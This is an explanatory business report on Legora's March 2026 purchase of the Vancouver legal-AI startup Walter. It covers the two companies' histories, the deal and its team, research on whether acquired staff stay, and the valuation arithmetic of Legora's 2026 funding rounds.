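# Legora's acquisition of Walter in March 2026

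## The purchase in brief and the two companies

On 11 March 2026 Legora, a Stockholm company that sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments, announced that it had bought Walter, a Vancouver startup with nine employees. Walter made an AI agent that took tasks from a lawyer's email inbox and edited documents in Microsoft Word. The day before, Legora had announced a $550 million funding round that valued it at $5.55 billion (*$550M Series D*, 2026). Walter was Legora's first acquisition, according to Business Insider's *AI legal giant Legora lands its first acquisition*, and the companies declined to disclose the price.

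### One contract in a law firm

Both companies sell to lawyers who handle contracts, and much of the work the companies want to shorten is clerical. In an ordinary case, the founder of a small software company might receive a confidentiality agreement from a larger business that wants to see her product plans. She forwards it to her lawyer and asks whether she can sign it by Friday.

The lawyer reads the email thread, opens the attachment and finds the right matter, a law firm's term for one piece of work for one client. The firm stores its files by client and matter in a document management system, such as the widely used iManage. There the lawyer looks for a precedent, which here means an earlier document that the firm reuses as a model for a new one, perhaps a confidentiality agreement it drafted for a similar client. There may also be a playbook, a written list of an organisation's preferred,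 acceptable and unacceptable contract terms. If the playbook allows a duty of secrecy of up to three years and the larger business has asked for ten, the lawyer knows what to change and how far to give way.

The lawyer then edits the contract in Word using tracked changes, also called a redline. Word records each change in the file so that the other side can see it and accept or reject it. Editing can cause small mechanical errors. If the lawyer deletes clause 6, for example, every later clause moves up by one, and a typed reference to "clause 9" elsewhere in the contract now leads to the wrong clause.

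Before sending anything, the lawyer may also produce a blackline, a document that compares two versions of a text and marks every difference. It overlaps with the redline, but it also shows edits made with tracking switched off. The lawyer then writes back to the founder, explains the changes that matter, attaches the files and saves the new version in the document management system.

The legal judgement in all this may take a few minutes, but the rest of the work takes longer, and the client pays for that too. Ryan Wilson, Walter's chief executive, came to the problem as such a client. *Startup Walter Reinvents Legal AI from an Outsider's View* (Lewis, 2025) quotes a video in which he said he had always felt that he underpaid law firms for their advice and overpaid them for the work. When Legora announced the purchase, it listed almost exactly the steps above, from the email's arrival to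 the client's reply, and said it wanted a single agent to carry out all of them.

Both companies build their products on large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to read instructions and write answers. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train the models, and legal AI companies connect them to the files and programs that lawyers use.

How much of the chain a product can take over depends on how it uses the model. *2026* (Parlow and Wilson, 2026), a post that Legora published on the day of the announcement, distinguishes chatbots, chained workflows and agents. With a chatbot, the founder's lawyer would paste in a clause, get back some suggested wording and do the rest by hand. A chained workflow runs a fixed sequence of prompts, each feeding the next, such as pulling out the clauses, comparing each with the playbook and listing the departures. If the founder's email mentions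 an older agreement with the same business, the workflow ignores it unless someone wrote a step for that. An agent chooses its own steps for a task, uses tools to carry them out, checks the result and returns finished work. It could, at least in principle, find the older agreement.

Parlow and Wilson, who had agents to sell themselves, complain that some vendors sell chained workflows as agents. The distinction is less clear in practice than in their post. Legora also offers a product called Workflows, which runs research, document review and drafting in sequence, with each step feeding the next, according to Hanson (2026) in *Legora*, a profile for the investment research publisher Contrary Research.

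### Legora up to March 2026

Legora dates its founding to 2023, but its chief executive, Max Junestrand, traced the idea to 2020 in an interview with Artificial Lawyer, *Max Junestrand, Legora* (2025). He said it began with a lawyer who had a summer job in the courts, summarising cases and finding similar ones. Sigge Labor and August Erséus, who later co-founded Legora, had come across some early language models, including Google's BERT, as had the lawyer and a physicist. According to Hanson, Labor and Erséus tried BERT on legal work and found that it could not handle the nuance of legal text, particularly in languages other than English. They shelved the project.

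In 2023 they returned to it with better models, built a working prototype and asked Junestrand, a software engineer, to run the company. They called it Leya. None of the three had a legal background, so Junestrand wrote to lawyers on LinkedIn and offered to buy them lunch and pay their hourly rate if they spent an hour explaining their business. Junestrand told the software company Pigment that the first paying client was a friend's mother.

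The first version of the software appeared in May 2023. By Legora's account, the founders met Mannheimer Swartling, Sweden's largest law firm, within a few weeks, and the firm gave them a conference room in its Stockholm office. They stayed for nine months, refining the software alongside the firm's lawyers, who got early use of it.

Y Combinator, a Californian programme that invests in very young companies and coaches their founders, took Leya into its Winter 2024 batch. The product was still simple. Hanson describes it as a private alternative to ChatGPT that was better at finding relevant passages for the model to work from. According to a job advertisement on Y Combinator's site from about that time, Leya went from no customer firms to more than 50 in three months. Hanson writes that by March 2024 it had nearly $1 million in annual recurring revenue, which is the yearly value of the subscriptions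 in force at a given date. A company that signed most of its customers last month will have collected far less than that figure.

The founders then stopped selling for six months to make the product more reliable. The product went on general release in October 2024, the date Junestrand gave on A Product Market Fit Show, a podcast for startup founders.

Leya changed its name to Legora four months later. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal GenAI Pioneer Leya Rebrands to 'Legora'* (2025) carried Junestrand's statement on 19 February 2025. At the same time, Legora released a Word add-in that let lawyers apply a playbook to the document they had open, and said its platform worked with iManage. So Legora was already connected to two of the programs from the contract example a year before it bought Walter. It also sold tabular review, a tool for much larger jobs that sets out a collection of documents as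 a grid, with a row for each document and a column for each of the lawyer's questions.

At that point the company had more than 200 clients in over 15 countries. On 24 March 2025 Legora (2025) announced its US launch, with a New York office and a partnership with the American law firm Goodwin, and reported more than 250 clients. A year later it had 800 in more than 50 markets, including corporate legal departments as well as law firms.

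Staff numbers grew even faster, though the starting point is uncertain. Legora said in its March 2026 funding announcement that it had grown from 40 people to 400 over the past year, but in its February 2025 post about its new name it had already put the team at 60. Either way, most of Legora's employees had been there for less than a year when it bought Walter.

### Walter up to March 2026

Walter began as Minutebook, which addressed a different problem. Wilson founded it in Vancouver in 2022 with Karl Campbell and Jon Conlin. A minute book is the file in which a company keeps its resolutions, share registers and other formal records. BetaKit's *After several tech exits, Minutebook founder raises $3.5 million* reports that Wilson had already founded and sold several companies, including Medeo, a telehealth app, and Ollie Order, which helped breweries sell their products.

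These records are often kept in several places. The cap table, which lists who owns a company's shares and options, may be in a specialised program such as Carta, the signed agreements in DocuSign, and the minute book in the law firm's iManage. Somebody has to copy data between them, which leads to mistakes. Minutebook offered a shared store that a law firm and its client could both open. According to Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software, a lawyer could generate an option grant or a share issue from the firm's own precedents and send it out for signature, and the client's records would then update automatically.

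The founders spent the first year building this and launched it publicly in June 2023, when they also announced C$3.5 million in seed money, a startup's early outside investment. (Vancouver Tech Journal specifies Canadian dollars; several other reports give only a dollar sign.) The investors included Rian Gauvreau, a co-founder of the legal software company Clio; Paul Geyer and Jason Robertson of the investment firm Nimbus Synergies; and Red Thread Ventures. Partners at leading Canadian law firms also invested, according to *Minutebook Targets Legal Industry with Fintech Platform* (Thomas, 2023). Minutebook ran the round on its own software and reported that this had cut the labour of its executives and its law firm by 95%, a figure the company measured itself from that one transaction.

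Minutebook became Walter in August 2023. In April 2024 Fasken, one of Canada's largest law firms, announced that Walter would automate a significant part of its early-stage legal work for technology startups (Fasken, 2024). By August 2024 Walter was offering the same kind of product to firms in the United States (Lewis, 2024, *Walter Expands into US Legal Tech Market*).

Conlin, Walter's co-founder, is a partner at Fasken. His profile on the firm's website, *Jon Conlin*, lists him as national co-leader of the Emerging Technology and Venture Capital group, which had taken Walter on. Fasken did not name him in the 2024 announcement or in the one a year later. The firm's lawyers may well have liked the software, but its use by a co-founder's own firm is weak evidence that other firms would buy it.

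Walter changed direction in 2025. According to Business Insider, it had been trying to draw lawyers to a new platform, and it now began building agents that worked inside Word and Outlook, where lawyers already spent their days. The records business continued at first. In June 2025 Fasken (2025) joined Walter's Joint Innovation Program to help shape an AI assistant for Outlook and for Walter's own platform. The tasks Fasken listed were still largely company administration: setting up entities, entering data and handling compliance. Walter's listing for the assistant in Microsoft's add-in store shows that the two products overlapped. With a Walter account, a lawyer could use the assistant to produce a blackline from two versions of a document or turn an email into an update to a cap table.

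The agent came out in the first week of September 2025. It edited Word files with tracked changes, fetched precedents from iManage and drafted the reply to the client with the documents attached, which covers most of the steps in the contract example. Wilson presented the older product as the agent's foundation. He told prospective users that Walter had built a thick layer of data and tools rather than a thin layer on somebody else's AI. But Legaltech Hub's later directory entry, *Walter by Legora*, describes a product for the inbox and the document management system and does not mention cap tables.

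Days after the launch, a second large Canadian firm, McCarthy Tétrault, joined the programme. Its lawyers tried new features in their actual work and reported back, according to Techcouver's *Walter Brings McCarthy Tétrault Into AI Legal Innovation Program* (2025). Walter also placed forward-deployed engineers with partners and associates at both firms. Such engineers work in a customer's offices and adapt the vendor's product to the customer's work, much as Legora's founders had done at Mannheimer Swartling. McCarthy Tétrault's arrival probably mattered more to Walter's prospects than Fasken's, since none of Walter's founders worked at McCarthy Tétrault.

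Wilson told Business Insider that Walter booked more revenue in the few months after the launch than in the previous three years combined. He gave no amounts, so his statement doesn't show how large the business was by March 2026. The comparison also favors the agent, because those three years include a period before the records product was on public sale, and booked revenue can mean the value of signed contracts as well as money received. Still, it suggests that law firms were more willing to pay for an agent in their inbox than for a new place to keep their clients' records.

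## How the deal was made and what Legora bought

At the end of January 2026, Ryan Wilson had never met Max Junestrand, Legora's chief executive. A mutual contact introduced them, and each demonstrated his product on their first call. Wilson told Business Insider, which first reported the deal, that the two companies were building many of the same features in a slightly different order. After a flight to Stockholm and dinner at a meatball restaurant, they shook hands on a deal.

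All this took about forty days, ending with the announcement on 11 March, which is quick for the sale of a company. A buyer normally checks the seller's accounts, its contracts with customers and staff, and whether it owns the code it is selling. Walter had nine employees, so Legora presumably had less to check than in most acquisitions. Legora was probably finishing its funding round in the same weeks.

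Lewis (2026), in *Walter Exit Adds to Vancouver Legaltech Momentum*, reported on 11 March that Walter's engineers had already travelled to Stockholm and were working alongside Legora's product teams. Canadian Lawyer's *Legora acquires Canadian agentic legal AI platform Walter AI* (2026) lists the deal as closed on 12 March, though that may just be the day the magazine recorded it. If the date is right, the engineers started work at Legora before the sale formally closed.

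Fasken, the law firm that had helped Walter develop its agent, acted for Walter in the sale. According to Canadian Lawyer, Walter's co-founder Jon Conlin led the legal team, and Fasken lists the sale among his client deals. The firm was also choosing an AI platform for its own lawyers at the time, and it later picked Legora, as Wilbur (2026) reported in *How Fasken helped build Legora's AI tool it now uses firmwide*. So Fasken was Walter's customer, development partner and legal adviser while it was considering the buyer as a supplier. Its praise for the deal therefore comes from a firm with several interests in it, though none of this is improper in itself.

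### The terms

Neither company disclosed the price or the form of payment. *Legora used its new US$550M cashpile to buy B.C. legaltech startup Walter* (Balakrishnan, 2026), a briefing for the Canadian business news site The Logic, suggests in its headline that Legora paid in cash from the new round, but gives no terms. Legora could equally have paid partly or wholly in its own shares. The date on which the two sides priced those shares would then matter a good deal, because the round nearly doubled Legora's valuation.

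Apart from the seed round of 2023, the only public figure for Walter's funding is Wilson's remark to Business Insider that the company had raised "millions of dollars". All nine employees had also invested their own money. Their returns depend on the price Legora paid and the rights attached to their shares, neither of which is public.

Legora credits Wilson with five company sales. The most recent before Walter was Ollie Order, which the software company Next Glass bought in 2021. He told Business Insider that these earlier sales gave him the luxury of putting culture over price, and that any deal had to reflect how close the team was. This may mean that he took less money than he could have got elsewhere. But he did not mention another offer, and he was about to work for the buyer, which gave him a reason to describe the choice that way. Walter's outside investors may have seen the price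 differently.

### The team

Wilson said the team had nine people. Tech.eu's *Legora makes first acquisition, as it expands North America presence* gives the number as ten and doesn't explain the difference. Nine is the more reliable figure because it comes from the chief executive and several outlets reported it.

All nine members of Walter's team were to join Legora. In emails quoted in BetaKit's *Walter acquired by Legora as legaltech sector consolidation continues*, Wilson said that eight of them were moving to Stockholm. Lauren Cappell, the chief customer officer, would lead Legora's Canadian operations from Toronto. Stockholm is nine hours ahead of Vancouver for most of the year, so a team that stayed in Vancouver would have shared almost no working hours with Legora's product staff.

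In its announcement, Legora named Wilson and Greg Bell as leaders of the Walter team. Bell, Walter's principal engineer, had been a general manager of Amazon S3, the online storage service where many websites and companies keep their files. Such experience is rare in a nine-person startup, and it is useful to Legora, whose customers want to run an agent across very large collections of confidential documents.

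Legora's staff had grown by about seven people a week over the past year, so it did not need an acquisition to add nine people, Walter's whole staff. But it could not easily recruit a group that had already built an agent for Word and Outlook together, with its engineers sitting beside the lawyers who used it. Business Insider similarly interpreted the purchase as a way to move faster.

### The technology

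According to BetaKit, Walter's website said the team would rebuild its core technology into Legora's platform. The engineers would have to make the features work with Legora's storage, permissions and screens, and would presumably rewrite much of the code. If so, the most valuable thing they brought was their knowledge of how to build the features and what had gone wrong the first time.

Legora already had a Word add-in and a connection to iManage, and Wilson told BetaKit that Walter's technology complemented work already under way at Legora. The announcement highlighted Walter's document editing and its integrations with iManage and Outlook. Along with what Wilson said about the first call, this suggests that Legora bought Walter to get features sooner that it would probably have built anyway.

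Canadian government records give a rough idea of how long Walter spent developing its software. The National Research Council, a federal agency that helps small companies pay for product development, made three agreements with Walter. *Design, develop and integrate e-signature module* records C$160,000 for the old Minutebook product, from May 2023 to March 2024. *Design and development of retrieval augmented generation pipeline for corporate law* was worth C$100,000 and ran from April 2024 to March 2025. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. The largest agreement, *AI Assist*, lists C$200,000 for an AI contract review platform, starting in November 2024.

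(The e-signature and contract review entries also give smaller "amended" values, and it is unclear whether the totals include them. Walter may not have received exactly the C$460,000 that the three agreements add up to.)

Walter therefore began working on retrieval about 17 months before it launched the agent in September 2025, and on contract review about ten months before. The work behind its 2025 change of direction started earlier than its own account of a pivot implies. Legora had far more engineers and already had some of the same features, so it would surely have needed less time than that to catch up. It seems plausible that the acquisition saved Legora some months, but neither company has given a figure.

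The contract review agreement was due to run until 30 March 2026, nineteen days after the sale became public. Canada had helped pay for technology that most of Walter's staff were about to rebuild in Sweden. It might still benefit, because Legora was expanding in Toronto and Wilson told Balakrishnan that the deal would give him more freedom to invest his own money in Canadian companies.

### The customers

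Wilson told Balakrishnan that Walter's clients would move to Legora's platform as Walter wound down. The companies named only two of these clients, Fasken and McCarthy Tétrault. Both are large firms, but they are a small addition to Legora's 800 customers. Neither company published Walter's revenue or the length of its contracts, so it is unknown how much income these clients brought.

Fasken began a formal evaluation of legal AI platforms in late 2025, before Wilson and Junestrand had met, according to Wilbur. The firm checked the candidates against a list of requirements and then ran a large pilot. Andrea Alliston, who leads knowledge and practice innovation at Fasken, said a decisive point in Legora's favour was that lawyers could work in either of the firm's two languages. Legora announced its purchase of Walter during the evaluation. Alliston said the purchase added to the firm's confidence,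 because Fasken's experience with Walter let it see more clearly how Legora's agents were developing.

So Walter helped Legora win Fasken, but Fasken was considering Legora anyway. A few months after the agent came out, Fasken, the customer that knew it best, was looking at other suppliers. Fasken had first used Walter in its technology and venture capital group, where the work is structured and repetitive, and it now wanted a platform for nearly 1,000 lawyers. Wilbur does not report whether Walter was among the candidates. If a nine-person company could not meet a need of that size, selling itself to a company that could was a sensible way to keep the relationship.

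Wilson told BetaKit that Legora already had a presence in Canada, including a team of legal engineers in Toronto. Decoder.ca, a technology news site, names McMillan and Stewart McKelvey as major Canadian firms that Legora serves. Lewis therefore overstated the deal's effect in writing that it gave Legora immediate entry into the Canadian market. Legora itself claimed only that the purchase would help it expand. Cappell's new job fits that account, because she knew Walter's customers and was the only member of the team whom Legora wanted in Canada.

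### The removal of a competitor

The purchase also took a rival product off the market. Legora and Walter were building many of the same features for the same kind of customer, and would have competed for more and more sales had they stayed separate. Regulators and economists sometimes worry about purchases like this because a buyer can use one to shut down a product that might have become a threat.

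Removing a competitor seems unlikely to have been Legora's main reason for the deal. Walter was very small, its known customers were all in Canada, and closing it still left Legora with much larger competitors. BetaKit lists Harvey, Clio and Spellbook among the startups in the market, along with the established publishers Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. Legora also planned to rebuild Walter's features, which it would not have done if it only wanted to get rid of them.

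A more plausible motive, though still a guess, is that Legora wanted to keep Walter from another buyer. Earlier in March, the Toronto company Spellbook had secured US$40 million in debt financing to buy smaller competitors, and it could clearly have used a Canadian team with an agent for Word. There is no public evidence that Spellbook or anyone else approached Walter.

### How far "acqui-hire" fits

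An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. In the simplest case, the buyer closes the product, drops the customers and gives the staff other work. Walter's sale resembles this in some ways. All the staff moved to Legora, most of them to the head office, and the product was to close. Business Insider wrote that Legora was "bulking up its talent roster" in a tight market for people who can build AI.

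But Legora hired these people to build much the same product again, and it also wanted to keep the customers. Fasken (2026) later described the acquisition as bringing Walter's technology into Legora's platform, but did not specify which features. "Acqui-hire" may therefore describe only part of the deal. A price close to the cost of recruiting nine senior engineers would suggest that Legora mainly wanted the team, while a much higher one would suggest that it also put a high value on the software or the customers.

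### Whether acquired staff stay

If most of the value lay in the team, the success of the purchase depends on the team staying. In *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, compared workers who joined a company through an acquisition with the company's other new hires. New employees of any kind are more likely to leave than long-serving staff, so comparing acquired workers with long-serving staff would make acquisitions look worse than they are.

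Kim used US Census Bureau records from 1990 to 2011 covering 3,700 startup acquisitions, 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires, according to his account in Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*. In an early version of the study, 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience. Somers reported these figures in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, an article for MIT's business school, where Kim was then a doctoral student.

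Kim attributes the departures to the fact that acquired workers didn't choose their new employer. People who apply for a job have considered whether the company would suit them. When a startup is sold, most of its staff have no say in the sale or the buyer, and some end up at a company they would never have applied to. In an earlier draft of the study, Kim argues that this makes the assignment of non-founding employees to a new employer close to random, which allows him to treat the acquisition as the cause of the departures. He also found a larger effect among high earners.

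Buyers do not pick startups at random, which weakens the argument. Some startups sell because they are running out of money, and their best people may already be looking for other work. Comparing workers with similar skills does not fully remove that problem. Still, Kim found a pattern that fits his explanation. He scored companies on how entrepreneurial they were, using the careers of everyone who had ever worked there. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the further apart the buyer's and startup's scores were, the more of the acquired staff left.

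If the first-year rates applied directly to Walter, about three of the nine would leave, compared with about one of nine ordinary recruits. Two colleagues leaving together to start a company would account for that difference, so what happened at Walter could neither confirm nor refute Kim's finding. The acquisitions in his data were also much bigger, averaging about 62 workers each.

Walter's staff differed from Kim's typical acquired worker in other ways too. Conlin stayed at Fasken, so at most two of the nine, Wilson and Karl Campbell, were founders, but all nine had invested in the company. Wilson says he negotiated with the team's interests in mind. The staff may have had more influence over the sale than employees usually do, though their shares did not necessarily give them the power to stop it. Legora was also an unusual buyer because it was a young startup with a mostly new staff,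 so the mismatch Kim measured was probably smaller here than when a large, old company buys a young one.

The move to Sweden, by contrast, may make Walter's employees more likely to leave and start their own companies. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim (2020) used the same census data and found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which acquired workers founded companies. Kim suggests that a new owner may not prioritize these employees' ideas, which makes them more likely to pursue those ideas elsewhere. According to a summary of the research for a workshop talk by Kim, the effect was stronger when the buyer moved the startup to its own location. Legora was moving eight people, led by a repeat founder, to another continent.

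The undisclosed terms could matter more than any of this. Buyers often pay part of the price later, or in shares that employees lose if they resign, because they expect some staff to leave. If Legora did that, Walter's team of nine had a financial reason to stay until the payments ended. If it paid them in full at the start, the money they had invested in Walter no longer gave them a reason to stay.

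## How the $550 million funding round was priced

Legora's Series D, announced the day before the Walter purchase, raised $550 million at a valuation of $5.55 billion. The venture capital firm Accel led the round, which usually means negotiating the price and investing one of the larger sums. Six earlier investors also took part: Benchmark, Bessemer Venture Partners, General Catalyst, ICONIQ, Redpoint Ventures and Y Combinator. Legora named seven new investors, including Bain Capital, Menlo Ventures and the investment arm of the software company Salesforce.

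Legora said it would use the money to expand in the United States. It was adding offices in Houston and Chicago to those in New York and Denver, and it planned to have more than 300 American staff by the end of 2026. About a quarter of its 400 employees worked in the United States at the time, according to Legal IT Insider's *Legora raises $550m Series D at $5.55bn valuation* (2026), so that number would have to roughly triple in under ten months. The funding announcement did not mention acquisitions.

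### Pre-money and post-money

A valuation can refer to the company just before the new investors' cash arrives (pre-money) or just after (post-money), and the two differ by the amount of that cash.

Suppose Legora had 100 million shares before the round. (The real number isn't public, but it doesn't affect the result.) At a pre-money valuation of $5.0 billion, each share is worth $50, so the new investors' $550 million buys 11 million new shares. The company then has 111 million shares worth a total of $5.55 billion, which is the post-money valuation. The new investors own 11 million of those shares, or about 9.9% of the company.

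If $5.55 billion had been the pre-money figure, the company would have been worth $6.1 billion afterwards and the investors would have bought only 9.0% of it. Legora did not specify in its March announcement whether the figure was pre-money or post-money, but a later announcement shows that it was post-money. On 30 April 2026 Legora extended the round by $50 million, bringing in the software company Atlassian and the venture arm of the chipmaker Nvidia. It gave the total raised as $600 million and the post-money valuation as $5.6 billion. In the example, the extra $50 million buys one million more shares at the same $50 price, making 112 million shares worth exactly $5.6 billion.

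Legora's $5.55 billion valuation was calculated by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares; it was not an offer to buy the whole company. Investors in such rounds usually get rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as being repaid first if the company is sold at a low price, so an employee's share may be worth less than an investor's.

### A threefold rise in five months

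In May 2025 Legora raised $80 million at a valuation of $675 million, according to The Next Web's *Legal AI platform Legora raises $550m at a $5.55bn valuation*. In October it raised another $150 million at $1.8 billion. Goodwin (2025), which advised Legora on that round and is also a customer, gives the same figures. The March valuation of $5.55 billion was just over three times October's, and Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Legora Raises $550 Million for US Expansion* (2026) called it a tripling.

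Legora's share price rose slightly less than its valuation. If the $1.8 billion was also a post-money figure, and Legora issued no other shares between the two rounds, the share price rose to about 2.8 times its earlier level. That is the $5.0 billion valuation before the new cash divided by $1.8 billion.

Investors had apparently discussed a higher price before the round was final. PYMNTS's *Legora Targets $6 Billion Valuation as Law Firms Rush to AI* relayed a report of talks at a $6 billion valuation, and Legora declined to comment.

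### Fifty-five times revenue

Young software companies seldom make a profit, so investors often compare their valuations with annual recurring revenue instead. Legora did not publish this figure with the March round, but its April statement said the figure had recently passed $100 million. Dividing the $5.55 billion valuation by $100 million gives a multiple of about 55. Asplund gives the same multiple in *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world*, an analysis for Sacra, which researches private companies.

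That multiple understates the price, because the investors agreed to it before Legora's recurring revenue reached $100 million. Asplund estimates that recurring revenue was about $50 million at the end of 2025. Patrick Forquer, Legora's chief revenue officer, put it at $70 million, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Legora*. On those figures, the investors paid 111 or 79 times Legora's recurring revenue at the end of the year. They were paying for sales they expected within weeks, and Legora did make those sales.

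Other companies that sell to lawyers were valued at much lower multiples of revenue. Asplund puts Clio, which makes software for running a law firm, at 12.5 times recurring revenue, and the publisher Thomson Reuters at 4.8 times revenue. Both were growing more slowly than Legora. An investor who pays 55 times revenue is betting that Legora's revenue will grow enough to justify the price before its growth slows to something like theirs.

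A rough calculation shows how much catching up that takes. Suppose an investor wants 25% a year for five years from a risky holding. Legora would then have to be worth about $17 billion in 2031. If the market by then values it as it values Clio now, it needs about $1.4 billion in recurring revenue, which means growing by nearly 70% a year from $100 million. If the market values it like Thomson Reuters, it needs about $3.5 billion and must slightly more than double every year. (Selling more shares along the way would raise both targets.)

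Both targets are possible. Hanson cites an estimate of $31.1 billion for the global legal technology market in 2026. The lower target is less than 5% of that spending. The higher one is over 11%, and Legora would have to win that share from companies that are also growing.

### Margins

The calculation assumes that a dollar of Legora's revenue is worth the same as a dollar of Clio's, which may not be true. When a lawyer asks Legora to review a thousand contracts, Legora has to pay for the language model that reads them, while conventional software costs very little to run once written. The difference appears in the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service.

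Junestrand described Legora's margins in late 2025 as "okay" but "not SaaS margins", according to Hanson. SaaS (software as a service) is conventional software sold by subscription. Legora does not appear to have published a margin figure. According to The State of AI, a website on business uses of AI, Legora investor ICONIQ projected an average gross margin of about 52% for AI products in 2026, compared with the 75% once expected of a healthy software business. Legora's investors would have paid 107 times its yearly gross profit at a 52% margin, compared with 74 times at 75%.

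Legora's pricing made the problem worse. It charged a flat rate per seat, or user, so when a lawyer used the product more, Legora's model costs rose but its income from that lawyer did not. In a January 2026 podcast, Junestrand conceded that per-seat pricing was "not the right pricing model", according to Stellar Moments' summary of the interview, *Legora's Max Junestrand* (2026). He expected customers to accept usage-based charges within three years and did not think margins were the priority while companies were still competing for market share.

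In June 2026 Legora introduced consumption-based pricing for Agent Pro, its most capable product, according to Hanson. Charging by use protects the margin on heavy users, but it makes recurring revenue harder to interpret because customers can cut their bills without cancelling.

### Prices and customers kept

Legora does not publish its prices. Hanson found a competitor's comparison that listed Legora at $3,000 per seat per year, with a minimum of ten seats. Asplund reports that Legora started at the same price, about a fifth of what its rival Harvey charged, and that both companies then discounted heavily and accepted six-month terms and as few as five seats. Asplund estimates that Legora's average contract fell from about $280,000 a year to about $100,000.

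Junestrand (2026) denies competing in this way. His letter *We just raised another $550 million*, published by Fortune, says that Legora doesn't "chase lower prices to close a deal". The company's own totals do show that the average customer is paying less. In April it had $100 million from a little over 1,000 customers, or roughly $100,000 each. By October it had $200 million from 2,400, or about $83,000 each. Discounts could explain that, but so could a change in who was buying. Corporate legal departments made up over 40% of new customers in the third quarter, and many of them need fewer seats than a large law firm.

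The October figures also work out to about $1,400 a year for each of the 140,000 legal professionals using the software, less than half the reported seat price. Some of them probably have access through a firmwide deal and rarely open the software.

A high multiple also depends on customers staying. If Legora lost a fifth of its revenue each year, it would have to replace $20 million of its $100 million before it grew. OnlyCFO's *Revenue Durability is Failing in the Age of AI* treats retention as a basic measure of a business's quality and criticizes most venture investors for just backing the fastest-growing companies because retention is hard to judge.

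Customer retention was especially hard to judge at Legora. The company grew from about 250 customers in May 2025 to 800 in March 2026, so more than two thirds had joined within the past ten months, and many had probably never faced a renewal. Asplund also reports that law firms were signing with both Legora and Harvey and moving seats between lawyers as projects changed. A firm that has both products can drop one quite easily.

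Crowell & Moring, an American law firm with more than 700 lawyers, provides some better evidence. It introduced Legora firm-wide in January 2026. Six months later, 91% of its lawyers had registered and nearly 70% of those used it at least weekly, according to Hanson. A firm that uses Legora this much is unlikely to cancel lightly, though it may well ask for a lower price. But this is one customer out of well over a thousand, and firms with disappointing figures have little reason to publish them.

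### The sceptics and the investors

The Next Web's March report said it was disputed whether Legora's or Harvey's valuation was sustainable at current revenue. Lawyard's *What Legora’s $550M Raise at $5.55Bn Means for the LegalTech Industry* reported a warning from the market research firm PitchBook that specialists with deeper data in one area of law could make broad platforms like Legora's interchangeable.

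Hanson considers the model makers a bigger risk to Legora than Harvey is. Legora builds on models from companies such as Anthropic, which released its own legal tools in February 2026 and a fuller product, Claude for Legal, in May. Junestrand told Legal IT Insider that customers buy software because they need a maintained solution, and that better models can only help Legora, since its software is built around them. In his Fortune letter he added that a better and cheaper model arrives every few months, which should also help Legora's margins.

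This answers the worry that better models would make Legora's software redundant, at least for customers who want a supplier to maintain it. But cheaper models help Legora's competitors just as much, and customers may demand that Legora pass on the savings. Legora also has to pay Anthropic's price for models that Anthropic can run at cost, so Legora is vulnerable if Anthropic sells legal software cheaply.

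Legora's investors put more weight on the size of the market. According to The Next Web, Menlo Ventures' investment case cited Anthropic research which found that current AI could in theory handle about 80% of legal tasks, while observed adoption in legal practice was 15%. Menlo saw the gap as a large untapped market. There is room for growth, but lawyers may have good reasons for doing some of those tasks without AI, such as the time it takes to check the results. The figures also don't show that Legora will be the company that fills the gap.

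Junestrand also argues for putting growth before profit because he expects the leading company in legal AI to take 90% of the market, according to Stellar Moments. If he is right, a dollar spent on winning customers now is worth much more than a dollar of margin. But some law firms pay for both Legora and Harvey, which is evidence against his prediction. If the market kept two leaders, the price competition would probably continue.

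A more general defence of such prices is that a venture fund makes most of its money from a few very large successes, so it has to find fast growth first. Carta's *7 Years to 100M ARR Used to Be Gold Now Its Bronze* makes a similar point, but notes that many of the fastest-growing AI companies have negative margins and compares their business to selling dollars for 90 cents. The description of Legora's margins as "okay" suggests they were better than that.

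Much of the public enthusiasm for Legora came from its investors. The title of a May podcast episode, 20VC's *Inside Legora* (2026), described the company as undervalued at $5.5 billion, and the episode included a projection of over $250 million in recurring revenue by the end of the year. The fund associated with the podcast had invested in the round.

### The second $550 million round

On 21 October 2026 Legora announced another $550 million, its Series E. The investment firm Atreides Management led the round at a post-money valuation of $8.8 billion, according to Dotson (2026), in *Legal AI startup Legora raises $550M at $8.8B*. The new investors included Fidelity, Capital Group and J.P. Morgan. Large fund managers of this kind tend to invest late in a private company's life, sometimes ahead of a stock market listing, as HedgeCo's *Legora Raised a $550 Million Series E at an $8.8 Billion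 Valuation* (2026) points out.

Legora's March and October rounds are easy to confuse because each raised $550 million. Harvey also raised $550 million in September, as Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey vs Legora* (2026) reported. Only the March round relates to the Walter purchase. Dotson's article gives $866 million as Legora's total funding after the Series E, but The Next Web's *NVIDIA and Atlassian back Legora’s $600m Series D in a $50m extension* had already reported that total in April. Adding the October round brings the total to about $1.4 billion.

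| | Series D, March 2026 | Series D with April extension | Series E, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead investor | Accel | Accel | Atreides |
| Money raised | $550 million | $600 million | $550 million |
| Pre-money valuation | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $5.55 billion | $5.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Part of the company sold | 9.9% | 10.7% | 6.25% |
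| Annual recurring revenue | $100 million (reached in April) | $100 million | over $200 million |
| Valuation as a multiple of it | about 55 | about 56 | up to 44 |

In October, Legora raised the same amount as in March for a much smaller stake, but investors paid less for each dollar of revenue. Its valuation rose by 57% between the rounds while its recurring revenue doubled, so the ratio of valuation to recurring revenue fell from 55 to 44. The actual fall was probably steeper, because the March ratio uses revenue that Legora reached only after that round.

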